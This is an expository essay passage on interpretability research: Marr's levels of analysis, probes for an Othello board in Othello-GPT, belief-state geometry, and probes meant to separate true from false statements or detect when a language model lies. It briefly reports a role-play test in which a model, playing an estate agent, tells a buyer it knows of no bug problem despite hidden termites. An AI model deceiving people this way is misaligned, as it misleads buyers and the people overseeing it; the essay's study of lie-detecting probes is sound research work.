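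The level of representation and algorithm describes how the register adds. The register might store numbers as decimal digits, add the last digits first and carry when a sum exceeds nine. With binary or Roman numerals, the steps would be different. The implementation level describes which physical parts carry out the steps, such as gears or transistors.

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) argue in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* that most commentators treat the computational level as describing what a device computes and forget that it also covers why the device computes that, which requires looking at the device's surroundings. Their example is a brain circuit that turns signals about the eye's velocity into signals about its position. The circuit performs mathematical integration, which is the right operation because an eye's change of position is the integral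 of its velocity. A scientist who knows this physical fact also knows what to look for in the circuit.

### From moves to a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the colour of the disc on each square.

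In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start, and nothing told the network that the squares form a grid. One version learned from championship games, drawn from about 140,000 the researchers had collected, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. The top prediction of the random-games version was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network. Memorised games cannot explain this, because a network trained without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, still erred only 0.02 percent of the time on games it had never seen.

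At the computational level, this network predicts which moves are legal, since nothing else about the next move is predictable in a random game. At the algorithmic level, the hypothesis is that it works out the state of the board and uses it to find the legal moves. At the implementation level, the network would represent the board as patterns in its activations, which are lists of 512 numbers.

Li and colleagues tested the hypothesis with probes that classified each square as black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20 percent, not much better than the roughly 27 percent on an untrained network. With a small neural network as the probe, the error rate fell to 1.7 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. This gap shows that the more powerful probe was not simply computing the board state itself.

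They then changed the activations in small steps until the probe read one square differently, for instance E6 as black instead of white. They had to repeat the edit at each later layer because the next layer otherwise tended to restore the original reading. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both wrong moves included and legal moves missed. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can produce. The impossible boards are the better test because the network cannot have learned to associate them with particular moves during training.

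### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way". *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later showed that linear probes had done poorly because of how the discs were labelled. Nanda and colleagues relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it was, and trained new linear probes on the same network. Accuracy rose from about 75 percent to 99.6 percent.

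A little algebra explains the jump. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let $t$ be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black exactly when $m \cdot t = 1$. Suppose that the activations contain $m$ and $t$ along two separate directions. A linear probe for "black" would then need numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ such that

$$a\,m + b\,t + c > 0 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad m \cdot t = 1$$

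No such numbers exist. The disc is black when $m$ and $t$ are both 1 and when they are both −1, and adding the inequalities for these two cases gives $2c > 0$. Adding the inequalities for the two cases in which the disc is white gives $2c < 0$, which is a contradiction. A nonlinear probe can avoid this problem because it can, in effect, multiply $m$ by $t$.

Two probes decode the board from the same network almost perfectly, one labelling discs by colour and the other by ownership. Nanda and colleagues intervened on the network with a far simpler method than earlier work had used, adding a "mine" or "yours" direction at each layer, which left 0.10 errors per position. But a successful intervention confirms both labels equally, because on any given turn, changing a disc from white to black is the same change to the board as changing it from "yours" to "mine" (or the reverse), and it makes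 the same moves legal.

The case for "mine" and "yours" rests on other evidence. Some of the network's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves, draw only on every second move, and this separates one player's moves from the other's. The computational level also supports the case. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) notes that the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's, not on their colours.

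The choice of labels affects which beliefs we attribute to the network. Someone who had forgotten which colour they were playing could believe that E6 is black without believing that E6 is theirs. If we described the network's beliefs using the black and white labels, we would attribute to it beliefs about colour that it may not need. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions", and they doubt that there is always a single correct label. They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity that appears in Newton's law.

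Besides ownership, the network uses information about which discs the latest move flipped. Nanda and colleagues trained another linear probe to find these discs. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of them, the network mostly predicted moves as if that disc had not been flipped, with 0.49 errors per position instead of 1.69.

### How the network gets to the board

A human player would keep track of the board by updating it after every move. An eight-layer transformer cannot do this for a game of up to 60 moves, because by the time it has computed the board after one move, too few layers remain to compute the next board from that result.

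In 2024, researchers examined what individual neurons in the network do. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron in the second layer shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule applies only to that part of the board. It gives the wrong result when B4 or C4 is actually "mine", and later layers then correct the error. In higher layers, the researchers found 610 neurons that each respond almost perfectly to the arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal. Their best guess was that the network has many such local rules, although they could not rule out that it also has a general procedure. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites this work as showing that Othello-GPT's world model is fragmented.

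Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs that the network used more than one method. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board, and this happened more often towards the end. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut might be enough to predict the legal moves. But altering the board representation changed the predictions late in the game too, which suggests that the network uses this representation alongside any shortcuts.

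Othello-GPT can represent a board while computing it by local rules of thumb, although some readers take those rules as evidence against a board representation. Marr's second level covers both representation and algorithm, and the rules concern only the algorithm. A cash register, for example, could hold a correct decimal total that it got from a long table of stored sums. Opening it up would refute the claim that it carries digits, but not the claim that it represents the total. The rules give a reason to expect odd failures, because each one can be wrong without affecting the others. A probe score averaged over ordinary games might not reveal these failures.

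Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, defend the board model with a method that needs no board labels. They trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello moves and looked for a mapping that aligned one model's activations with another's. The activations often matched closely, with similarity scores of 73 to 97 percent on random games even when the method had no paired examples to learn from. They consider this considerably stronger evidence than the earlier probes.

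A structure shared by seven models could represent the board, but it could also be a set of shortcuts that all of them learned from the same games. The models that Yuan and Søgaard compared had trained on only 20,000 games each. Between 24 and 38 percent of their top moves in random games were illegal, so whatever they had in common was not yet an accurate representation of the board. With the full set of random games, illegal moves fell below 0.1 percent. Even then, the error rate was between 2.8 and 6.2 percent when the models had to produce two moves in a row.

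### Same board, same future

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, doubt that legal predictions and accurate probes are enough to establish a world model. They illustrate the problem with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the grid, still makes a legal next move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

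In their own tests, Vafa and colleagues examine longer continuations. If two lists of moves lead to the same board, exactly the same continuations are legal after both. A network that tracks the board should accept the same continuations after both lists, which they call compression. If two lists lead to different boards, some continuation will be legal after one and illegal after the other, and the network should tell them apart, which they call distinction. Both tests use only the network's outputs.

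They applied these tests to both versions of Othello-GPT and to transformers they trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. In the table, a perfect score is 1, and the distinction column gives the share of distinguishing continuations that the network got right.

| Network | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 |
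| Taxi rides, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Taxi rides, random routes | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A linear probe on the taxi networks identified the current intersection more than 90 percent of the time, and nearly all the networks' predicted turns were legal. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by routes from the random-routes network, the map had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. So a probe can find the right location in nearly every case even when the network's behaviour doesn't fit any possible city.

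The Othello results are more favourable to the board hypothesis than the paper's general message suggests. The network that passes is the one trained on random games, which Nanda and colleagues also studied. The other network, which predicts expert moves, scores zero partly because the test is strict. Vafa and colleagues count a move as accepted if the network gives it a probability above 1 percent, and they count a single disagreement in 30 sampled continuations as a failure. In random games, each legal move usually has a probability well above 1 percent. A network that predicts experts will rightly give many legal but terrible moves a probability near 1 percent, where a tiny difference can change whether a move is accepted. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* proposes a test without such thresholds, partly because the results are sensitive to them.

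In another test, Vafa and colleagues replaced 10 percent of each network's moves with random legal ones. The network trained on random games completed 97 percent of its games without an illegal move, while the one trained on championship games completed only 5 percent. Training on a wide range of positions seems to produce a more reliable internal representation of the board than training on good play.

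A later paper by some of the same researchers, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, is harder to reconcile with a board model. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) retrained networks on small invented tasks in which the right answer depended only on the state of the board, to see how they generalised. If a network organises games by board, it should treat two lists of moves alike when they lead to the same board and differently when they don't. Their Othello networks instead tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal next moves. The researchers point out that if several such groupings can be decoded from the activations, a standard probe cannot show which one the network uses.

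This result is compatible with the interventions on Othello-GPT, which changed individual squares and got the right moves. Retraining may use whatever information is most accessible near the output, where the network has to produce the set of legal moves anyway. But the result does suggest that the board is a step toward listing legal moves, and that the network may not readily use it for a new purpose. A person who believes that E6 is black, by contrast, can use that belief to choose a move, settle a bet or describe the board to a friend.

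### Predicting what a probe should find

In the Othello studies, researchers guessed a representation and then looked for it. A good theory at the computational level should instead predict which information a network needs. Shai, Marzen and colleagues developed such a prediction for networks trained on sequences from a known random process in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024).

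Take a process with two hidden states, A and B. At each step it emits a 1 or a 0. State A emits a 1 with probability 0.8, and state B with probability 0.3. An observer sees only the digits and starts out thinking the two states equally likely. Suppose the first digit is a 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the process was in state A is now

$$P(A \mid 1) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 0.73$$

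The process may then change state. If each state persists with probability 0.9, the probability of A at the next step is

$$0.73 \times 0.9 + 0.27 \times 0.1 \approx 0.68$$

The observer should therefore expect another 1 with probability 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.3, or about 0.64. If a second 1 appears, the probability that the process was in A rises to 0.85, and if a 0 appears it falls to 0.38.

Shai and colleagues write the whole update as one formula. If $\eta$ is the list of current probabilities and $x$ is the new symbol, the new list is

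$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}, \qquad \text{here} \quad T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.08 \\ 0.03 & 0.27 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each entry of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ and moving from one state to another. For instance, 0.72 is 0.8 × 0.9, the chance that A emits a 1 and stays in A. The denominator adds up the entries of the numerator so that the new probabilities sum to 1. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), the numerator is (0.375, 0.175), and dividing by 0.55 gives (0.68, 0.32), as before.

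They call each such list of probabilities a belief state. With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points that an ideal observer can reach may form an intricate pattern, which for one three-state process is a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on symbols from this process, without showing it the hidden states, and fitted a linear map from its activations to the correct belief states. The fractal appeared in the mapped activations gradually during training, and it was still there when they fitted the map on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the pairing between activations and belief states, the map sent every point to the middle of the triangle.

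The researchers used another process to test whether the network kept more information than it needed to predict the next bit. The process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ, so an observer also has to work out where the process is in its cycle. Many of the 36 possible belief states give the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later bits. Distances between the belief states decoded from the network correlated strongly with distances between the true belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$) and much more weakly with differences in next-bit predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all layers.

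Othello fits the same theory. In a game of random moves, the board determines the probabilities of everything that can happen next, so an ideal observer's belief state is a board. If we swap the colours of all the discs and also swap whose turn it is, the same sequences of moves remain possible. An ideal predictor therefore needs to know only which discs are "mine" and which are "yours", not which are black. Someone who had worked through the theory first could have chosen the right probe labels from the start. With human players, the board would not be enough, because earlier moves are also evidence of how well the players play.

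The theory specifies which information should be present somewhere, but not its form. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly, yet a linear map does not recover the belief states from it. A transformer may not have to store a belief state at all, since it can look back at the whole input every time. The networks were also tiny, and the processes had only three to five hidden states.

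"Belief state" is a technical term here, and it covers less than a belief. It does cover how a state should change with new evidence, which Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria barely address. The decoded probabilities changed as Bayes' rule requires. However, Shai and colleagues did not alter them to see whether the predictions changed, so they showed that the network carries the right credences but not that it uses them. Researchers have shown that Othello-GPT does use its decoded representations.

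### Which level a belief belongs to

A probe links a pattern in the activations, which belongs to Marr's implementation level, to a label from a theory of the task, such as "E6 is mine", which belongs to the computational level. It shows little about the algorithm, the level between them. Intervening on the pattern reveals part of the algorithm by showing that later steps depend on it. Researchers had to trace neurons to learn what those steps are.

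Which of Marr's levels a claim about belief belongs to depends on one's account of belief. For a functionalist, it belongs mainly to the algorithmic level, because a functional role depends on how states affect one another, whatever they are made of. For an interpretationist, it belongs to the computational level, because it describes what the whole system does and what goal that serves. An interpretationist should therefore give more weight to the compression and distinction tests than to any probe.

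Nanda and colleagues describe their intervention as an attempt to "make the model believe in an altered board state". Much of this description is defensible, because the internal state that represents a square changes with each new move, combines with the states for other squares to determine which moves are legal, and affects the output. But Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board in only one way. It cannot suppose that E6 is black, lie about it, or wish it were so. The experiments give unusually good evidence that the network represents a certain content and uses it, but they cannot test whether its attitude to that content is belief, because the network has no other attitude to compare it with.

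Marr's levels are harder to separate in language models. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* places neurons and circuits at the implementation level. But the same trained network can run on different chips, so on a stricter reading only the chips are the implementation, and a direction in the activations belongs to the algorithm. The two readings differ mostly in how they label the same parts.

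The problem at the computational level is more serious because a language model's task could be to predict text, to follow instructions, or to write the program a user wants, and each task calls for different internal states. Researchers knew from the rules of Othello which contents to look for, and even then they began with the wrong labels. They have no comparable theory of what a model must keep track of when it processes a news report. A researcher who labels a direction "true" assumes that the model sorts sentences by whether they are true rather than by whether people tend to write them.

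## Probes that separate true statements from false ones

Researchers first trained truth probes hoping to catch the falsehoods that language models often state with confidence. If a model internally represents a sentence as false even while writing it, a probe could flag the sentence before anyone relies on it. The early papers described the information these probes detect as the model's "internal belief" or "latent knowledge".

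### Training on labelled statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, suggest that a model trained to predict the next word might track truth because doing so can improve its predictions. Text that follows "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to correct the mistake, while text that follows "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to discuss other planets. The model may still write falsehoods, because it generates one word at a time and cannot revise earlier words. Given the opening "Pluto is the smallest", GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is wrong, although the sentence could have ended correctly.

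Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of the false ones by swapping in a value from another row of a table, so that hydrogen's atomic number became 34. They ran the sentences through two of Meta's models, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b, and trained a small neural network, the probe, to predict from the models' activations whether each sentence was true. To check that the probe had learned more than facts about one subject, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

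At the best layer, the probe's average accuracy was 71 percent for OPT and 83 percent for LLaMA2. Accuracy for LLaMA2 ranged from 69 percent on statements about elements to 92 percent on statements about cities. The same classifier scored only 54 percent on activations from BERT, an older language model, so a statement's truth is not easy to tell from its wording alone. The probe's scores also did not simply track the probability the model assigned to each sentence. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times higher than "The world is round and rotates", but the probe scored the first at 0.03 and the second at 0.62. The probe was less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT had written, classifying 56 to 64 percent correctly, or up to 71 percent after Azaria and Mitchell adjusted the cut-off between "true" and "false".

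The labels in this method record what is true, not what the model believes. If OPT had a false belief about indium, a probe that read the belief correctly would disagree with the label, and training would penalize it. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that accuracy was low on elements and animals because the models had read less about them. That is plausible, but accuracy would also be low if the models had accurate beliefs about animals and the probe failed to find them.

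### Consistency instead of labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). A model should not believe both a statement and its negation, for example that cats are mammals and that they are not. CCS looks for a direction in the activations that satisfies this rule.

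For each yes-or-no question, the researchers write one text that answers "Yes" ($x^+$) and one that answers "No" ($x^-$), and run both through the model. A probe then turns each activation into a number $p$ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible, on average over all the questions:

$$L = \big[\,p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\,\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

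Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to a statement and 0.2 to its negation. The two numbers should add up to 1 but add up to 1.1, so the first term of the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. The second term is the square of the smaller number, 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. Without the second term, a probe could get a loss of 0 by answering 0.5 to everything.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, reading comprehension and common-sense questions. Its accuracy averaged 71.2 percent over five models, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a linear probe trained with labels. They also began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, which a model trained to continue text may imitate. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This is some evidence that CCS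 detects beliefs, which should persist when a prompt changes the model's answers. But the evidence comes from a single model, because the misleading prompts had little effect on most of the others.

The loss has an obvious loophole. Take a probe that outputs 0 whenever the text contains the word "not" and 1 otherwise. For every statement and its negation,

$$L = [\,1 - (1 - 0)\,]^2 + \min\{1, 0\}^2 = 0$$

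This probe achieves a perfect loss without tracking truth. Burns and colleagues anticipated this problem, so before training they subtracted the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" text's activation and the average "No" activation from each "No" text's. A linear probe can then do little to separate the two groups, because its weighted sum has the same average in both. A nonlinear probe can still tell them apart if their activations are spread differently around their averages.

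### Adding the word "not"

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the year before they proposed their four criteria for belief. They trained probes on layers 60, 56 and 52 of Meta's LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier with the original six topics and a seventh, on capital cities. The classifier did well on affirmative sentences about a topic left out of training, with accuracies from 69 percent on elements to 97 percent on capitals, which overlap with the cities topic.

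They then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50 percent.

| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after extra training | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
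| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |

Five of the six probes trained only on affirmative sentences did worse than guessing on negated ones. Additional training gave the probes the affirmative version of every test sentence, plus negated sentences from the other topic (for the test on facts, 550 negated sentences about companies). Accuracy still never rose above 63 percent. If the probes were detecting the network's belief about the earth's orbit, adding "doesn't" to a sentence about that orbit should have reversed their answer.

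CCS did no better. Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on pairs of plain statements and their negations. Its loss was very low, between 0.003 and 0.013, but its accuracy at the three layers was 55, 57 and 50 percent. Accuracy can't fall below 50 percent, because the method doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true" and the researcher picks the more accurate reading. The average output was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones at layer 60, and 0.99 and 0.01 at layer 56. At these layers, the probe had learned to distinguish affirmative sentences from negated ones, which subtracting the averages was meant to prevent.

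The probe behind these figures was a small neural network, which can exploit a difference in spread. This may be why a later study got 82 percent using CCS on similar pairs from a newer model. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that a very low loss is no evidence that CCS has found truth, but they did not show that CCS always learns to detect "not".

### Properties that coincide with truth

Adding negated sentences to the training data might fix this problem, but Levinstein and Herrmann expect others to replace it. They compare truth probes to an image classifier that has only seen cows on grass and camels on sand, and so calls a cow on a beach a camel. The settled truths researchers train on also tend to be widely accepted, acceptable to say in public and written like encyclopedia entries, so a probe that detected any of these properties rather than truth would score well.

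Varying the data can help distinguish a probe for truth from probes for some related properties, but not all. For example, separating truth from wide acceptance requires truths that most people reject and falsehoods that most people accept. Researchers can find some of these among common misconceptions, but they have no agreed labels for disputed questions, such as whether a higher minimum wage raises unemployment, where a belief probe would be most useful. Labeling mistakes add to the problem. Azaria and Mitchell's dataset includes the statement that humans have five senses, which is doubtful, although many textbooks repeat it. If it is labeled "true", a probe for "appears in textbooks" will outscore a probe for truth on that statement.

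Another possibility is that a probe detects whether the model is recalling stored knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, a 2025 paper, concludes that internal states mainly reflect such recall, not whether what the model says is true. A probe for recall would do well on simple facts, because a model usually recalls those correctly.

CCS avoids labels, but its rivals are even more numerous. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. Let $h$ be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, and let the probe output

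$$p(x^+) = h, \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h$$

Both terms of the loss are then zero. The property could be whether the question mentions an animal, or whether it has an even number of letters. The "not" detector is the case where $h$ is 1 for every question.

The proof shows that such probes could exist, but training may not find them, because the activations may not carry the property in a form the probe can read. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. In one experiment, the model read film reviews, and the probes were supposed to recover whether each review was positive. The researchers randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead predicted the added word perfectly.

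When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have been detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the text matched the one in the sentence about Alice, rather than anything about opinions.

CCS also tended to agree with a simpler method that ignores consistency and takes the direction along which the paired activations vary most. This suggests that CCS finds whatever is most prominent in the activations. Truth was prominent in many of the original datasets, which would explain the early success. Linear probes trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so labels keep a probe from detecting "Banana" instead. But the probe may still detect another property that matches the labels, such as wide acceptance.

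### One direction for truth and one that flips

Levinstein and Herrmann's accuracy of 37 percent on negated facts is more informative than 50 percent would have been. A probe that had learned nothing relevant would be guessing, but this one was wrong in a systematic way. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer an explanation. They studied Meta's LLaMA3-8B on six topics, with an affirmative and a negated version of every statement, and approximated each activation as

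$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau\, p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for the topic, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The vector $t_P$ flips with negation: among affirmative statements the true ones lie further along it, but among negated statements the false ones do.

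Suppose that $t_G$ is (1, 0) and $t_P$ is (0, 1.2), and leave out the average. A true affirmative statement then sits at (1, 1.2) and a false one at (−1, −1.2). A probe trained only on these will naturally settle on the direction (1, 1.2), which separates them widely. A true negated statement sits at (1, −1.2), and the probe gives it a score of

$$1 \times 1 + 1.2 \times (-1.2) = -0.44$$

The probe therefore classifies a true negated statement as false. By the same arithmetic, a false negated statement scores 0.44 and is classified as true. If $t_P$ were shorter than $t_G$, the probe would still classify negated statements correctly, though by a smaller margin. In this account, the model represents truth in a way that works for both affirmative and negated statements, but the probe mixed that representation with something else because of the training sentences the researchers chose.

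Bürger and colleagues trained a probe on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements so that it could separate the two directions. It was right 94 percent of the time on topics left out of training. An ordinary linear probe trained on the same data did just as well, which suggests that balancing the data was the main fix. Isolating $t_G$ helped on less familiar material. Their probe scored 75 percent on statements joined by "and" or "or", compared with 70 percent for the ordinary one.

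They also tested the probes on role-playing scenarios. In one, the model played an estate agent who needed to sell a house with hidden termites, and it told the buyer that it knew of no problem with bugs. On 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, their probe was right 95 percent of the time, the ordinary probe 79 percent and CCS 73 percent. The sample was small, and one researcher sorted the replies by hand, but the scenarios were very unlike the training sentences about cities and elements.

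Two findings limit the claim that $t_G$ is truth itself. After Bürger and colleagues deleted both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. Evidently some feature specific to that topic correlates with truth there, which is the kind of alternative to truth that Levinstein and Herrmann had in mind. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested 16 models and found that common probing methods give no reliable direction that transfers between settings. Sometimes the probes did worse than asking the model directly.

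They also found that models encode truth and falsehood asymmetrically, and that a separate signal marks statements that are neither. In Bürger and colleagues' formula, a false statement is the exact mirror image of a true one, and every statement must be one or the other. The formula may fit well because their datasets contained only clearly true or clearly false statements.

### Unfamiliar wording

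In these tests, researchers trained a probe on one kind of sentence and tried it on another. When it failed, either the probe or the model could be at fault. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these cases by training a new probe on each kind of sentence. If the new probe also cannot separate true sentences from false ones, the model's own representation has probably deteriorated.

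They took Azaria and Mitchell's sentences and three sets of exam-style questions and changed the wording while keeping the facts. They added typing errors and stray punctuation, negated the sentences, reordered the words to sound like Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"), and translated the sentences into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar the results were by their perplexity, which reflects how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

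They measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. For LLaMA 3.1 8B on Azaria and Mitchell's original sentences, AUC was at least 0.96, both for probes and for the model's own judgment of whether a statement was true. AUC fell as perplexity rose, with a slope of −0.43 for a linear probe and −0.64 for the model's judgment, so the model's judgment deteriorated faster than the probe. AUC fell with perplexity across ten models, but by very different amounts. The slope was only −0.07 for the small Gemma-3 4B but −1.53 for LLaMA 3.1 70B, the largest model in the study. AUC held up no better on questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

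Negation, however, did not lower the AUC of the new nonlinear probes, which supports Bürger and colleagues' view that the earlier failure came from how researchers had trained their probes.

How much this counts against belief depends on the change. A person who can't make out a sentence full of typing errors doesn't stop believing what it says, and the same may be true of a model. The effect of translation is harder to explain this way. Translating the sentences into French and Spanish did not noticeably raise perplexity, so they were apparently not unusual for the model, but it lowered AUC more than the changes that did raise perplexity. A person who reads both languages and believes that Paris is in France should accept the sentence in either. If the model's representation of truth depends on the language, it is tied to particular sentences more closely than a belief should be. However,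 some of the drop may come from errors by the translation software.

### When the probe and the answer disagree

When asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, but a probe on its activations gives "yes" only a 0.10 probability of being correct. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce the question of whether such disagreements mean that models know the truth and say something else. Earlier papers had often answered too quickly. Some researchers had concluded that they do, because probes tend to be slightly more accurate than models' answers.

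Liu and colleagues compared linear probes with the answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. These are the accuracies for GPT-J, in percent:

| Questions | Model's answer | Probe | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| General yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| Science exam questions (SciQ) | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Factual claims (CREAK) | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

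They attribute much of the gap to calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. The probes were well calibrated on all three sets, while the models' answers were poorly calibrated on two of them. If the activations contain only weak evidence for "no", a model may still say "yes" with great confidence, and a probe may give "no" a 55 percent chance. Over many such questions, the probe will be right slightly more often than the model, but the model doesn't firmly know the correct answer to any of them.

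A model would look like it was lying if the probe was confidently right and the model's answer was confidently wrong. Such cases were rare except on CREAK, where the probes also made many errors. GPT-J's answers on CREAK were no better than chance, which suggests that the prompt failed to get an answer at all. Liu and colleagues used one prompt for each dataset and think a better one would probably change the CREAK results substantially. On the science questions, averaging the probe's output with the model's answer worked better than using either alone, so the model's answers drew on some information that the linear probe missed.

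The comparison also gives the probe an advantage, because the probe learns from many labelled examples and the model gets none. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, the model beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe still led by 1.7 points on BoolQ.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, make a stronger case that models know more than they say. They define a model's knowledge of a question by how well it ranks the possible answers:

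$$K = \frac{\text{pairs with the correct answer ranked above the incorrect one}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer}}$$

$K$ can be computed from a probe's scores or from the model's output probabilities. The researchers say that a model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a clearly higher $K$ than any method based on outputs. They tested versions of LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a given book or who married a given person, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model. On average, $K$ was 40 percent higher for the probe than for the best method based on outputs. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for LLaMA.

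For 9 percent of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer once the researchers had added it to the list. Poor calibration cannot explain why the correct answer never appeared, but the difference between recalling and recognising might. The model has to come up with the answer, whereas the probe reads the activations while the model processes the question together with a suggested answer. Similarly, many people can't remember who wrote a book but can pick out the name from a list. This difference doesn't explain all of the average gap, because Gekhman and colleagues also asked the models to judge suggested answers, and the probe still did better. But the probe had learned from labelled answers, so some of its lead may again come from training.

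A model's answer to a single prompt is a poor measure of belief, as the coin flips on CREAK suggest. The probe's output has a different weakness, because a probe can turn a model's activations into accurate, well-calibrated probabilities that play no part in what the model does. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. His niece could make excellent forecasts by reversing everything he says. Her forecasts would depend entirely on his, but he would not believe them and would keep buying the wrong shares.

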